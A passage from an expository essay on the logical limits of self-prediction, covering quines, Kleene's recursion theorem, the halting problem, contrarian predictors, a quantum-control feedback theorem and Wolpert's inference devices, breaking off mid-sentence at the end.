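# Logical and computational limits on complete self-prediction

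## Describing, predicting and verifying oneself

The limits on self-prediction are theorems in mathematical logic and in computability theory, the study of which questions a mechanical procedure can answer. They concern systems used to describe, predict or verify themselves, such as a program that forecasts its own output or a set of axioms used to try to prove that those same axioms are safe to rely on. A *self-model* is anything a system stores or computes that represents its own workings or behaviour. The theorems bear on a question about reasoning: if reasoning well required an accurate self-model, how accurate could that model be?

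In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent system of axioms with enough arithmetic has sentences it can neither prove nor refute, and that it cannot prove its own consistency. In 1936 Alan Turing showed, in substance, that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Later writers named this the halting problem. In 1955 Martin Löb showed that a theory that proves "if this sentence is provable, it is true" about some sentence already proves that sentence. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem, published in 1938, is the only one of these main results that establishes an ability instead of a limit. It guarantees that a program can obtain and use its own full text.

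Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) conjecture in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that an AI system can keep improving itself without human help only if it can recover an adequate description of the part being improved and simulate how that part behaves. The description need not copy every parameter, and they acknowledge that their formal results do not settle whether current language models fall short. The theorems constrain the conjecture whether or not it is right. Capable reasoning cannot depend on a self-model that no reasoner could have, since capable reasoners exist.

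How much the theorems rule out depends on what the self-model is used for. In *self-description*, a system has its own complete program text. In *self-prediction*, it states its output before producing it. In *self-verification*, it proves that its own conclusions or actions meet a standard, such as truth or safety.

A small program, here called Counter, can illustrate all of them. Counter measures the length of its own text in characters, then repeatedly applies a rule to that number: halve it if it is even, triple it and add one if it is odd. When the number reaches 1, Counter prints how many steps it took. The text, which appears in full further down, is 200 characters long. Starting from 200, the rule gives 100, 50, 25, 76, 38 and eventually 1, and Counter prints 26.

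Counter achieves self-description, because it must have its own text to measure it. To predict itself, it would have to output 26 before it finished counting. To verify itself, it would have to prove something about the result, such as that 26 is the right count.

Succeeding at one of these tasks does not guarantee success at the others. A note from yesterday's run that reads "Counter prints 26" is enough to predict the output correctly, but it contains none of Counter's text. One can also prove things about the output without being able to predict it. No step can reduce the number by more than half, so 200 needs at least eight steps to reach 1, and any number that Counter prints must be at least 8.

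### Programs as numbers, and proofs as numbers

A program is a text, so another program can take it as input, as compilers and virus scanners do. Computability theorists number these texts, which turns a question about programs into a question about whole numbers. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) apply this numbering to AI agents. A saved model together with the code that runs it is a finite string of bits, and hence a number $p$. The function that program $p$ computes is written $\varphi_p$. The numbering works for any agent that can be stored in a file.

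The function $\varphi_p$ may have gaps, because a program can run forever on some inputs. A procedure is *total* if it stops with an answer on every input. It can be hard to tell whether even a short program is total. One example is Counter, changed to accept any starting number instead of its own length. The German mathematician Lothar Collatz conjectured in the 1930s that the rule leads every starting number to 1, but decades of later work brought no proof, so during that time nobody knew whether the changed program was total. A version that stops after a million steps is total by construction, but it sometimes returns "no answer yet".

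Totality matters here because a forecast or verdict is useful only if the computation that produces it finishes. Moser and colleagues therefore require the automatic gate in their model, which accepts or rejects an agent's proposed changes to itself, to be total.

Verification needs a notion of proof. A *formal theory* is a fixed set of axioms and rules, defined so that a machine can check whether any finite list of formulas is a proof (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*). The standard example, Peano arithmetic, has axioms for zero, "the next number", addition, multiplication and mathematical induction. A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation.

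Peano arithmetic is about numbers, and at first sight it has no means of stating anything about proofs. Gödel supplied the means by numbering the formulas. Sider, in *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, sets out a simple scheme. Each symbol has a small number; the sign 0 has the number 1, and the equals sign has 5. To code a string of symbols, one raises the first prime to the power of the first symbol's number, the second prime to the power of the second symbol's number, and so on, and multiplies the results. The formula 0 = 0 becomes

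$$2^1 \times 3^5 \times 5^1 = 2430.$$

Factoring 2430 recovers the formula, since every number has only one factorisation into primes. A proof is a list of formulas, so the same method turns a proof into a single, very large number. Other schemes work equally well if the translation is mechanical in both directions.

With the coding in place, "this list is a proof of formula A" becomes a statement about two numbers. Checking a proof always terminates, and the theory can prove every true statement of this form and refute every false one. "A is provable" becomes "there is a number that codes a proof of A". If A has a proof, the theory can show this by exhibiting it. If A has none, a search through the numbers never ends, and the theory cannot always prove that no proof exists.

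The coding also permits a form of self-reference. For any property of numbers that the theory can express, one can mechanically construct a sentence D such that the theory proves "D holds if and only if the code number of D has the property". Logicians call this the diagonal lemma. Popular accounts describe D as a sentence that says of itself that it has the property, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises caution with such figures of speech. The theory proves that D and the statement about D's code number have the same truth value, not that they mean the same thing. The theory's sentences are about numbers, and they can be read as statements about its proofs only through a code that its readers chose.

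### A program that prints its own text

A program cannot print its own text just by putting that text in quotation marks after a print command. The quotation would leave out the print command and the quotation marks. Adding them to the quotation makes the program longer, so it needs a still longer quotation, and this repeats forever.

The way out is to store a description with a hole in it and to use that description twice. In the programming language Python, the description can be the string `'c = %r; print(c %% c)'`. The mark `%r` is the hole: Python replaces it with whatever text the program supplies, in quotation marks. The doubled `%%` comes out as a single `%`. Next, the program gives the string the name `c`. Last comes the instruction `print(c % c)`, which fills the hole in `c` with `c` itself and prints the result. The complete program has 41 characters:

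```
c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)
```

Filling the hole by hand confirms that the output matches the program. Both begin with `c = `, continue with the string in quotation marks, and end with `; print(c % c)`. The string is used twice, once as the form with the hole and once as the text that fills it. Programmers call such a program a quine, after the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine.

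A program that can rebuild its text need not print it. Counter rebuilds its own and measures it:

```
c = 'c = %r\nn = len(c %% c)\nk = 0\nwhile n > 1:\n    n = 3*n+1 if n %% 2 else n//2\n    k = k + 1\nprint(k)'
n = len(c % c)
k = 0
while n > 1:
    n = 3*n+1 if n % 2 else n//2
    k = k + 1
print(k)
```

The expression `c % c` again gives the whole seven-line text (each `\n` in the string stands for a line break). The second line sets `n` to the length of that text, and the rest applies the rule and counts the steps.

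John von Neumann arrived at the same design in the late 1940s, when he asked how a machine could build another machine as complicated as itself. In his solution, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, a constructor A builds any machine whose blueprint it receives, a copier B duplicates blueprints without interpreting them, and a controller C directs the two. The machine also carries a tape with the blueprint of A, B and C. The controller first has B make two copies of the blueprint. It then has A build a new machine from one copy and attaches the other copy to the new machine. The blueprint describes A, B and C but not itself, so the regress never starts. Like the Python program, the machine uses its description once as instructions and once as something to copy.

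Von Neumann believed that machines below a certain critical size could build only machines simpler than themselves, while machines above it could build their equals or better. Zhang and colleagues apply this threshold to AI systems that improve themselves. They also note that a drawback of the design is that a new function has to be added twice, in the working part and in the description. In Counter, adding three spaces after `k = 0` requires adding them to the string as well, so the text grows by six characters.

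### The recursion theorem

Counter relies on a quirk of Python's text formatting, and one might suspect that other languages and other tasks would each need a trick of their own. Kleene's recursion theorem removes the suspicion. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* (2020) gives, it runs as follows. Let $f$ be any total computable function from numbers to numbers, and regard it as an edit that turns each program into some other program. Then there is a number $e$ such that the programs $e$ and $f(e)$ compute the same function:

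$$\varphi_e = \varphi_{f(e)}.$$

So whatever the edit, some program behaves exactly the same after it as before. On each input, the original and edited programs either give the same output or both run forever. Their texts may be quite different. The theorem does not guarantee that $e = f(e)$, because the edit that turns every $x$ into $x + 1$ changes every number.

To prove this, for each number $x$, let $b(x)$ be the number of a program with these instructions: on input $y$, first run program $x$ on the number $x$; if that run stops with a result $v$, run program $v$ on $y$. One can write these instructions down without running anything, so $b$ is total even where program $x$ would run forever. Some program, with number $k$, computes $f(b(x))$ from $x$, and since $f$ and $b$ are both total, program $k$ always stops. Now let $e = b(k)$. On input $y$, program $e$ first runs program $k$ on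 the number $k$, which gives $f(b(k)) = f(e)$. Program $e$ then runs program $f(e)$ on $y$, so it outputs whatever program $f(e)$ outputs. The proof depends on running program $k$ on its own number, just as the Python program fills the hole in `c` with `c`.

An easy consequence, and the form programmers would find most useful, is that for every computable function $g(x, y)$ there is a program $e$ with $\varphi_e(y) = g(e, y)$. In other words, one can write a program with a blank marked "my own text" and use the blank in any computation, and some program will behave as though the blank held its own text. If $g(x, y) = x$, the program prints itself. Other choices of $g$ give a program that adds its own number to its input, or one that stops when its input is its own number and runs forever on every other input.

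*Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* (Imamura, 2026) applies the construction to a practical problem in computer security. Before two servers, A and B, exchange confidential data, each must confirm that the other is running the expected program. It does so by comparing a fingerprint of the other's program, a short code computed from the program, with a reference value. If a programmer writes A's fingerprint into B, B's fingerprint changes. Writing B's new fingerprint into A then changes A's fingerprint, so B has to be corrected again, and so on without end. Imamura's tool PyReflect turns program templates, in which a name stands for the full source text of a server, into Python files that rebuild one another's texts byte for byte from stored data. Each server then computes the other's fingerprint itself. If the servers run from packaged images instead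 of plain source files, each has to rebuild the other's image before taking the fingerprint. In Imamura's test, this took about a hundred times as long as fingerprinting the source alone.

Logic therefore does not rule out complete self-description, but a given system may still lack it. Zhang and colleagues find no evidence that current language models have complete access to their own parameters and machinery. They present this as a judgement about architecture that does not follow from Kleene's theorem.

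### What the text leaves open

Counter has its full text from its second line onwards, and that text determines everything Counter will do, but the output is not easy to read off the text. If one blank is added after `k = 0`, in both the code and the string, Python ignores it, the length rises to 202, and Counter still prints 26. With two blanks the length is 204 and the output is still 26, but with three the length is 206 and Counter prints 88. This jump is not apparent from looking at the text. To find it, one has to carry out the steps or discover some mathematics that replaces them.

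A program that has its own text can simulate itself. Zhang and colleagues use the recursion theorem to construct a program that simulates its own text for at most $T$ steps, which Nigel Cutland named "introspection". The limit $T$ is essential to their argument because the theorem covers only total edits, and an unlimited simulation of a program that never stops would itself never stop. The simulation records the program's first $T$ steps, so it includes the output only if the program produces it within those steps. The record is a self-prediction only if it is complete before the real output appears, which the recursion theorem does not guarantee.

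Someone can work out in advance that Counter will print 26 and announce it, and Counter will still print 26, because its computation doesn't use any forecast. But a program that has its own text can also run a predictor on that text and make its output depend on the forecast. The recursion theorem permits this just as it permits a program to measure its own text, and Turing's result on halting uses this possibility. *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) describes the same loop in a physical setting. A predictor must state by a deadline which bit an experiment will record, while the experiment's controller runs that same predictor on a description of the experiment. According to the paper, the resulting obstacle comes from self-reference, not quantum indeterminacy.

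## Why a forecast that the system can act on can be made false

A program whose output depends on a forecast of that output can make the forecast false. The proof is a diagonal argument that shows how to construct, for any predictor, a program whose output that predictor gets wrong.

### A program that does the opposite of its forecast

Let P be a total predictor, that is, a procedure that takes the text of any program and always stops with an answer. For simplicity, consider only programs that print a single 0 or 1. The *contrarian program* for P rebuilds its own text, which the recursion theorem permits, and runs P on it. If P returns 0, the program prints 1. If P returns anything else, the program prints 0. In the style of Counter it takes two lines:

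```
c = 'c = %r\nprint(1 if P(c %% c) == 0 else 0)'
print(1 if P(c % c) == 0 else 0)
```

The code assumes that Python's library contains the predictor as a function named `P`. Otherwise the programmer would have to write P's instructions twice, once in the program and once in the string.

If P returns 0, the program prints 1, and if P returns 1, the program prints 0, so either forecast is false. If P returns something noncommittal, such as "cannot tell", the program prints 0, and P avoids an error only by making no forecast. So no total predictor correctly forecasts the output of every program. This holds even if P only has to forecast programs that stop, because the contrarian program does stop. P always returns an answer, and the program then prints one digit.

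The proof does not depend on how P works, so a specific example may help. Let P simulate any program for up to a million steps and return whatever the program prints in that time, or 0 if it prints nothing. When P is given its contrarian program, it simulates a program that itself runs P. Simulating each step takes P at least one step of its own, so the simulated program cannot finish its call to P within a million steps. P reaches its limit and returns 0, and the contrarian program prints 1. Raising the limit to a billion steps does not help, because the contrarian program for the new P runs the new P and takes correspondingly longer.

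If P had no limit, it would simulate each program until the program printed something. It would never be wrong, because it would report only outputs it had already found. But given its contrarian program, P would simulate a program that runs P, which simulates a program that runs P, and so on. The program would never print anything, and P would never return a forecast. No predictor for all programs can both always return a forecast and never be wrong.

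### The halting problem

Turing once explained to the British computer scientist Christopher Strachey why no program can determine, for every other program, whether it will stop. Strachey forgot the details, but he later published a version of the argument that takes only a few lines, in a letter to *The Computer Journal* (Strachey, 1965).

Suppose a function T takes any routine and returns True if the routine would stop and False if it would run forever. Strachey's routine passes itself to T. If T returns True, the routine jumps back to its start, gets True again and never stops. If T returns False, the routine stops at once. T is wrong either way, so no such function exists.

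The contrarian program gives another proof that T cannot exist. If T existed, we could build a predictor that first calls T on a given program. If T returns True, the predictor runs the program to its end and reports what it printed. If T returns False, the predictor reports that the program never stops. This predictor would always halt with a correct answer, which the contrarian program rules out.

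If a program stops, an observer who waits long enough will see it stop. If it returns to exactly the same state as before, the observer can detect that it will repeat itself forever. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, point out that the hard cases are programs that neither stop nor repeat. They describe a program that searches for ever larger pairs of twin primes, such as 11 and 13, and prints a digit for each new pair. Nobody knows whether there are infinitely many such pairs, so the program might one day print its last digit and keep searching forever without finding another.

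No program can compute how long to wait before concluding that a program of a given length will never stop. Only finitely many programs have that length, so among those that stop, one takes the longest. If a program could compute an upper limit for that time from the length alone, it could settle the halting problem by running each program until the limit had passed, but no program can settle the halting problem. Svozil concludes in *Undecidability everywhere?* that the longest running time grows faster than any computable function of the length.

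Turing's own theorem was slightly different. His machines were supposed to print the binary digits of a number forever, so a machine that ran out of digits had failed. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers*, calls a machine circular if it never prints more than finitely many digits, and circle-free otherwise. He proved that no program can tell, for every machine, which kind it is. The proof also explains the word "diagonal". If a program could pick out the circle-free machines, it could list them all, and a further program could then take the first digit of the first machine, the second digit of the second machine and so on, and change every one of them:

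| | Digit 1 | Digit 2 | Digit 3 | Digit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | **0** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Machine 2 | 1 | **1** | 0 | 0 |
| Machine 3 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 1 |
| Machine 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | **1** |
| Changed diagonal | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom sequence differs from machine 1's output in the first digit, from machine 2's in the second, and so on down the list. But a program computes this sequence and prints digits forever, so the program must have its own row in the list. The program would then have to print the opposite of what it prints at the digit where its row crosses the diagonal.

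The word "halt" does not occur in Turing's paper. Hamkins and Nenu find the self-referential halting proof in a textbook that Kleene published in 1952, and credit the name of the problem to Martin Davis. They also show that the circle-free problem is strictly harder than the halting problem, so proving the circle-free problem unsolvable is the weaker result. But Turing also proved that no program can decide whether a given machine will ever print a 0. This question is nearly the same as the halting question, because one can alter a machine to stop as soon as it prints a certain symbol, or to print a special symbol just before it stops. Hamkins and Nenu therefore think it fair, with some qualification, to credit Turing with the halting theorem.

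### A predictor with a deadline

The halting problem concerns programs that may run forever, whereas a laboratory device has finite memory and limited time. Svozil asks what would change if every computation had to be finite. In principle, a predictor could then simulate the system long enough to learn the result, but it is unclear whether it could finish in time to be useful, or what would happen if the predictor had to predict itself.

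Wani and colleagues show in *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* that the contrarian program still works under a strict time limit. They consider laboratory systems that control quantum experiments by following a protocol, a finite text that specifies the settings, the timing and how to read the result. The predictor, A, is deterministic and has a declared maximum running time. It receives the text of a protocol and must forecast the bit that the experiment will record.

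Two things must be possible within one run of the experiment. The controller must be able to run A on a text that it supplies, and it must be able to send A's answer to a two-way switch before the final measurement. Together they form a *feedback path*, a route by which a forecast about a run can influence that same run. Theorem 1 of the paper states that if the available protocols allow such a path, they include a protocol $C_A$ whose recorded bit $X$ is

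$$X = 1 - A(C_A),$$

where $A(C_A)$ is the forecast that A gives for that very protocol. The controller obtains the protocol's own text through the recursion theorem, runs A on it, and sets the switch to the opposite of the answer.

The declared time limit takes the place of the totality condition used earlier, because it lets the controller schedule the switch for a time when the forecast must be ready. The self-referential program at the core of the protocol is longer than A by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever A is. If A's time limit grows only polynomially with the length of A's text, so do the time and equipment needed for the whole experiment. Replacing A with a slower and better predictor therefore does not help against the protocol built from the replacement.

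The simplest physical version uses a Mach–Zehnder interferometer. In this device, a half-silvered mirror splits light between two paths, and another mirror recombines it in front of two detectors, $D_0$ and $D_1$. A component on one path shifts the phase of the light by an angle $\varphi$. For a single photon, the chances that each detector fires are

$$\Pr(D_0) = \cos^2(\varphi/2), \qquad \Pr(D_1) = \sin^2(\varphi/2).$$

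With a phase of 0, the photon always reaches $D_0$, which counts as the result 0. With a phase of $\pi$, it always reaches $D_1$, which counts as 1. If A forecasts 0, the controller picks the phase $\pi$ and the result is 1. If A forecasts 1, the controller picks the phase 0 and the result is 0. The phase has to settle before the photon arrives at the phase shifter, so the design includes a delay long enough for A to finish.

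Real optics would occasionally send the photon to the wrong detector and so make the forecast true by accident. Wani and colleagues bound the probability of this, among runs in which exactly one detector fires, by approximately

$$\frac{1-V}{2} + \sin^2\frac{\delta}{2} + \frac{1-\eta}{\eta}\,d.$$

Here $V$ measures the quality of the interference (1 is perfect), $\delta$ is the error in the phase, $\eta$ is the share of photons that the equipment detects, and $d$ is the chance of a spurious click. The invented but plausible values $V = 0.98$, $\delta = 0.1$ radians, $\eta = 0.5$ and $d = 0.0001$ give about 1.3%, so the forecast would be wrong in nearly 99 runs out of 100.

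Wani and colleagues present the optical design under the heading "Experimental proposal" and state that the study created no new data, so they did not run the experiment. They cite nobody who has. Running it would mainly test the optics, because the false forecast follows logically from the feedback path. They acknowledge that classical computing would be enough in principle, and the two lines of Python above do the same thing without optics, once someone supplies a P.

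### Cutting the feedback path

The argument requires that the forecast arrive before the act and be able to influence the same run it describes. If the program gets the forecast by running its own copy of the predictor, the predictor must also be deterministic, so that the copy gives the same answer as the original. If any of these conditions fails, the argument no longer guarantees a false forecast, but some ways of removing the conditions are less effective than they seem.

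Suppose someone runs P on the contrarian program and locks the answer in a safe until the program has finished. The program can still run its own copy of P, and because P is deterministic, the copy returns the same answer, which the program can then contradict. Sealing a forecast protects it only if the program also cannot compute it, for instance because P's text is secret or because P takes longer to run than the program has. The philosopher Ismael, in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, defines a counterpredictive device as one that acts counter to any *revealed* prediction of its behaviour. A device that can run the predictor itself can do this without anyone revealing the prediction to it.

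In this case, if P tosses a coin to reach its answer, the program's copy of P may get a different result, so the forecast in the safe has a chance of being true. Randomness does not help once the controller receives the actual forecast. Wani and colleagues consider a predictor that uses quantum noise or certified random bits. The controller waits for the bit that this predictor produces in the current run and then inverts it, so the forecast is certain to fail, however unpredictable the bit was beforehand.

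If the controller has to set its switch within a millisecond and the predictor needs a second, the forecast cannot affect the result. The forecast may then be correct, but it comes too late to count as a prediction.

A forecast can also influence later runs without becoming false. Suppose P forecasts that a program will print 0 on Monday, and it does. On Tuesday the program reads that forecast and prints the opposite, 1. Monday's forecast is still true. For Tuesday's run, the old forecast is part of the input, and a predictor can take it into account like any other input.

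Wani and colleagues turn this into a design rule. They call a controller "Gödel-safe" if no analysis of the running protocol's description can reach a control that can still affect the result of that run. The rule permits ordinary feedback, in which sensor measurements steer the experiment. It also lets the system analyse the running protocol if the analysis goes only to a log, an audit or a later run. Engineers could enforce the rule by keeping programs and data in separate memories, using hardware that blocks access to certain regions of memory, or not connecting the predictor's output to the relevant controls.

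Separate memories alone would not be enough. Counter rebuilds its own program text from a string it carries as data, so it never reads the program from memory. A controller that could do the same and had a copy of the predictor would recreate the feedback path without accessing the protected region. The rule therefore has to restrict what the controller can compute as well as what it can read. Wani and colleagues acknowledge the general point by requiring any alternative safeguard to stop every protocol from running the predictor on its own description.

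Following the rule makes a system less flexible, as quantum error correction illustrates. A quantum computer makes frequent errors, and a classical program, the decoder, has to infer them from measurements and send corrections before the quantum state decays. Existing decoders already comply with the rule, because they apply a fixed routine to the measurements and have no access to their own programs. But the rule would prevent a future decoder from checking its queue of pending instructions and rescheduling its work when the queue grows long, or from auditing its computing load and adjusting its own parameters during the run. Designers would have to allow in advance for the longest time that each computation could take.

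Such a decoder may not be dangerous without the rule, since inspecting a queue does not by itself make a decoder act against the forecast. Theorem 1 rules out a guarantee that a predictor is right about every protocol in the class, but its counterexample is a protocol that somebody would most likely have to write on purpose. This is still a good reason to cut the path when the system needs a worst-case guarantee, as Wani and colleagues argue for error correction. If good average performance is enough, losing flexibility may do more harm than an occasional false forecast.

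Prediction can still be difficult after the path is cut. The twin-prime program never consults a forecast, yet its future is unknown. An interpreter, a program that runs any program it receives, contains no predictor and is not designed to contradict one. Even so, no predictor can decide for every input whether the interpreter will halt. It halts on a given input exactly when the program in that input halts, so predicting this one fixed program is as hard as the whole halting problem, as Hamkins and Nenu explain.

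### One failure for each predictor

These theorems show that every total predictor gets some program wrong. This is much narrower than the claim people often take from them, that no system can predict itself. Different predictors may fail on different programs, and there need not be a program that all of them get wrong. For example, the contrarian program for P prints either 0 or 1, so either the predictor that always answers 0 or the one that always answers 1 is right about it. If P is the predictor that stops after a million steps, a similar predictor with a high enough limit would also forecast that program correctly, but it would get its own contrarian program wrong.

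Some programs predict their own output perfectly. One example is a program that prints "my next line will be 0" and then prints 0. A program can also act on a forecast without making it false. If it runs P on its own text and prints whichever digit P returns, P is right every time. The false forecast comes from the instruction to do the opposite of what P predicts, so a system without that instruction, or something with the same effect, may be able to learn what it will do without making the forecast false.

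Hamkins and Nenu quote a number of writers on Turing's result, and two of the quotations show how easily it is overstated. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter links the halting problem to the idea that fully understanding oneself leads to absurdities. But the theorem concerns forecasts, and Counter has its own complete text without any absurdity. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes the proof as a formal version of an old argument that perfect introspection is impossible, because it would let you work out what you were going to do in ten seconds and then do something else. This is a fair account of someone who is able and inclined to do something else, but it gives no reason why a person of fixed habits should be wrong about what they will have for breakfast.

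The result also does not depend on randomness in the system. In *Physical Unknowables*, Svozil distinguishes determinism from predictability. Each step of a system can follow from the previous one by a computable rule, even though no general method can answer some questions about the system's whole future, such as whether it will ever stop. The contrarian program is deterministic, so anyone who has seen P's answer knows what the program will print.

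Wani and colleagues describe their theorem as a worst-case limit. A predictor that fails on its contrarian protocol may still be accurate on the vast majority of ordinary ones. The diagonal argument shows only that a predictor fails at least once, so it gives no estimate of how often the predictor fails.

### A description is enough

The textbook proof of the halting theorem shows that the argument does not depend on any form of self-knowledge, even though the contrarian program rebuilds its own text. Hamkins and Nenu present the proof with a program $q$ whose instructions do not refer to $q$. The program takes the text of any program $p$ as input and uses the supposed halting test to determine whether $p$ would stop if given its own text as input. If the answer is yes, $q$ runs forever; otherwise, it stops.

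The contradiction arises when someone runs $q$ on its own text. The test then has to determine whether $q$ stops on that input, and $q$ does the opposite of whatever the test returns. This proof does not need the recursion theorem, because someone else supplies the text to $q$. Svozil describes this as forcing the program into the paradoxical task by feeding it its own code.

A system can therefore make a forecast about itself false even if nobody has told it which program is its own. For forecasts of output, $q$ can be changed so that, for each text $p$, it obtains P's forecast of what $p$ will print when given $p$ as input, and then prints the opposite digit. Suppose $q$ runs once on each of a thousand unlabeled program texts, one of which is its own. In 999 of the runs, $q$ contradicts a forecast about another program, which does not affect whether that forecast is true. In the remaining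 run, the forecast is about $q$ on that very input, and $q$ makes it false by following the same instructions as in the other runs.

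## Predictors that are part of the world they predict

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knows every force and the position of every particle, and can see the future as clearly as the past. The contrarian program already rules out such an intellect if a machine can obtain its forecasts and do the opposite. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, reaches the same conclusion without such a machine. His argument relies only on the fact that a predictor is a physical thing, so its own answers are events in the universe it predicts.

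### Inference devices

Let $U$ be the set of all histories that the laws of physics permit, where each history $u$ covers the whole universe for all time. Everything a predictor does is part of the history, so it is a function of $u$. Wolpert uses two such functions. The *setup function* $X(u)$ describes how the predictor starts out, including its data, its program and the question it has to answer. The *conclusion function* $Y(u)$ gives its answer, 1 for yes and −1 for no, and each answer must occur in at least one history. Wolpert calls the pair $(X, Y)$ an *inference device*. The target of the prediction, such as the weather at noon, is also a function of the history, $\Gamma(u)$.

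A device *weakly infers* $\Gamma$ if, for every value $\gamma$ that $\Gamma$ can take, some setup guarantees the right answer to the question "Is $\Gamma$ equal to $\gamma$?" In symbols, for every $\gamma$ there is a setup $x$ such that all histories with $X(u) = x$ satisfy

$$Y(u) = 1 \text{ if } \Gamma(u) = \gamma, \qquad Y(u) = -1 \text{ otherwise.}$$

Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, gives an example with only three histories:

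| History | Setup $X$ | Conclusion $Y$ | Target $\Gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| c | 1 | −1 | 2 |

Setup 1 works for the question "Is $\Gamma$ equal to 1?" because it leaves histories a and c open, and the device correctly answers yes in a and no in c. Setup 2 works for "Is $\Gamma$ equal to 2?" because it leaves only history b open, where $\Gamma$ is 1 and the device answers no. So the device infers $\Gamma$.

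Setup 2 brings about a history in which "no" is right, without revealing anything about $\Gamma$. As Wolpert says, his definition counts a right answer as a success even if the device reached it by accident. This leniency strengthens his impossibility results, since a device that fails a lenient test would also fail a stricter one, but it weakens the possibility results. In any universe with at least three histories, every function has some device that infers it, but the device in Wolpert's proof only has to say "no" after its setup has forced a history where "no" is correct.

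### The question a device gets wrong

When the target is the device's own conclusion, $\Gamma = Y$, a right answer to "Is $Y$ equal to −1?" would require $Y = 1$ exactly when $Y = -1$. No history satisfies this condition, so no setup guarantees a right answer.

Therefore no device infers itself, and every device fails to infer at least one function, which in plain words is the question "Will you answer no?" This can also be put as a question about physics. Suppose the device answers at eleven o'clock. Take every possible state of the universe at eleven in which its display reads "yes", and use the laws of physics to work out what each state becomes by noon. Then ask the device whether the universe at noon will be in none of the resulting states. In a classical universe, where two different states never merge into one, this is the same question as before, although it mentions only the state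 of the universe at noon. Loading the correct answer into the device beforehand does not help, because the loaded answer is correct only if the device does not repeat it.

A second device may be able to infer what the first one misses. But a team of Laplace's demons that cover one another's gaps, together with an overseer that picks the right demon for each question, is itself an inference device, so it cannot infer its own conclusion.

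$X$ and $Y$ are functions on a set of histories, and the proof assumes nothing about how the device gets from $X$ to $Y$, so it does not depend on chaos or quantum chance. It covers both pocket calculators and oracles, which are imagined devices that answer questions no program can answer. The halting theorem is about programs, so it would not apply to an oracle for the halting problem, but Wolpert's theorem would. The definitions also do not refer to time, so the same proof rules out an infallible general-purpose instrument for observing the present and an infallible general-purpose record of the past.

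The proof depends on requiring a device to be able to answer every yes/no question about its target, including the one that negates its own conclusion. If "Is $Y$ equal to 1?" were the only question, every device would infer itself, since $Y$ equals 1 exactly when the device answers yes. Wolpert acknowledges that many of his results depend on this "seemingly innocuous requirement". He defends it by arguing that anyone who really knows something can answer questions about it however they are phrased. That argument is reasonable for facts outside the device, but less convincing when the question is about its own answer. For example, a person who cannot truthfully answer "Will your reply to this be no?" does not necessarily lack any self-knowledge.

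### Two devices that predict each other

Two devices are *distinguishable* if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other. One device infers another if it infers the other's conclusion. Wolpert proves that no two distinguishable devices can infer each other. If they did, the first would have a setup that guarantees that their conclusions match, $Y_1 = Y_2$, and the second would have one that guarantees $Y_2 = -Y_1$. Because the devices are distinguishable, some history contains both setups, where $Y_1 = Y_2 = -Y_1$, which is impossible.

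He illustrates this with a rectangular grid that has a purple and a yellow particle at every point, each with its spin up or down. Each grid point counts as one possible history. The purple device's setup is the row, and its conclusion is the purple spin, with up for yes and down for no. The yellow device's setup is the column, and its conclusion is the yellow spin. Here is a small grid of this kind:

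| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | purple up, yellow up | purple down, yellow down |
| Row 2 | purple up, yellow down | purple down, yellow up |

In row 1 the two spins agree everywhere, so the purple device, set to row 1, correctly answers "Is yellow up?" whatever the column. In row 2 they are opposite everywhere, so setting the device to row 2 gives the right answer to "Is yellow down?" The purple device therefore infers the yellow one. The yellow device cannot also infer the purple one, because that would require a column in which the spins are opposite everywhere, and every column crosses row 1, where they agree. The same problem arises in a larger grid with another pattern.

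Devices that are not distinguishable can infer each other. For example, a single switch might control two instruments, making them show the same reading in one position and opposite readings in the other. Each instrument infers the other, because nobody can set them separately. Three devices can form a ring in which any two are distinguishable and each infers the next. Each device has a switch that makes its reading agree with the next device's when off and disagree when on. Disagreements around the ring must cancel out, so the number of switches that are on is always even. Any two switches can still take any positions, because the third adjusts. Wolpert proves that such rings are possible, but not if the setups of all the devices can vary freely at once.

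Wolpert also defines a stricter relation, *strong inference*, to capture what it takes for one machine to emulate another. The first device must be able to force the second into any setup and still be right about the second's conclusion. No two devices can strongly infer each other, whether or not they are distinguishable, so a universe can contain at most one device that strongly infers all the others. He jokingly calls this part of a "monotheism theorem".

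Inference in one direction remains possible, even between a machine and its later self. Wolpert treats the same computer at two different times as two copies of one device, and he shows that a device can infer a distinguishable copy of itself. So his theorems do not rule out a guaranteed forecast, made at eleven o'clock, of the conclusion the machine will reach at noon. But if the setups at the two times can vary freely, a machine with such a forecast cannot also have a guarantee, at noon, of correctly inferring what it concluded at eleven.

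A device is also limited in which questions about itself it can pose. Wolpert calls a device *self-aware* if it has a third function that represents which question it is answering. If it has ten questions, each answerable with yes or no, there are twenty pairs of question and answer. Asking about every pair separately ("Am I now posing question 7 and answering no?") would therefore take twenty questions. Any device with a finite number of questions has the same shortage, because there are twice as many pairs as questions. The count rules out only a separate question for each pair. It does not make any particular fact about the device impossible to determine, since five well-chosen yes/no questions are enough to identify one of twenty pairs.

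### How accurate a fallible device can be

All of these theorems concern guarantees. Wolpert also considers what happens if each history has a probability and a device only has to be right most of the time. Since answers are 1 or −1, multiplying the device's answer by the correct one gives 1 if the device is right and −1 if it is wrong. The average of this product is the chance of being right minus the chance of being wrong. Wolpert takes that average under the best setup for each question and then averages over the questions. For a target with $n$ possible values, the accuracy is

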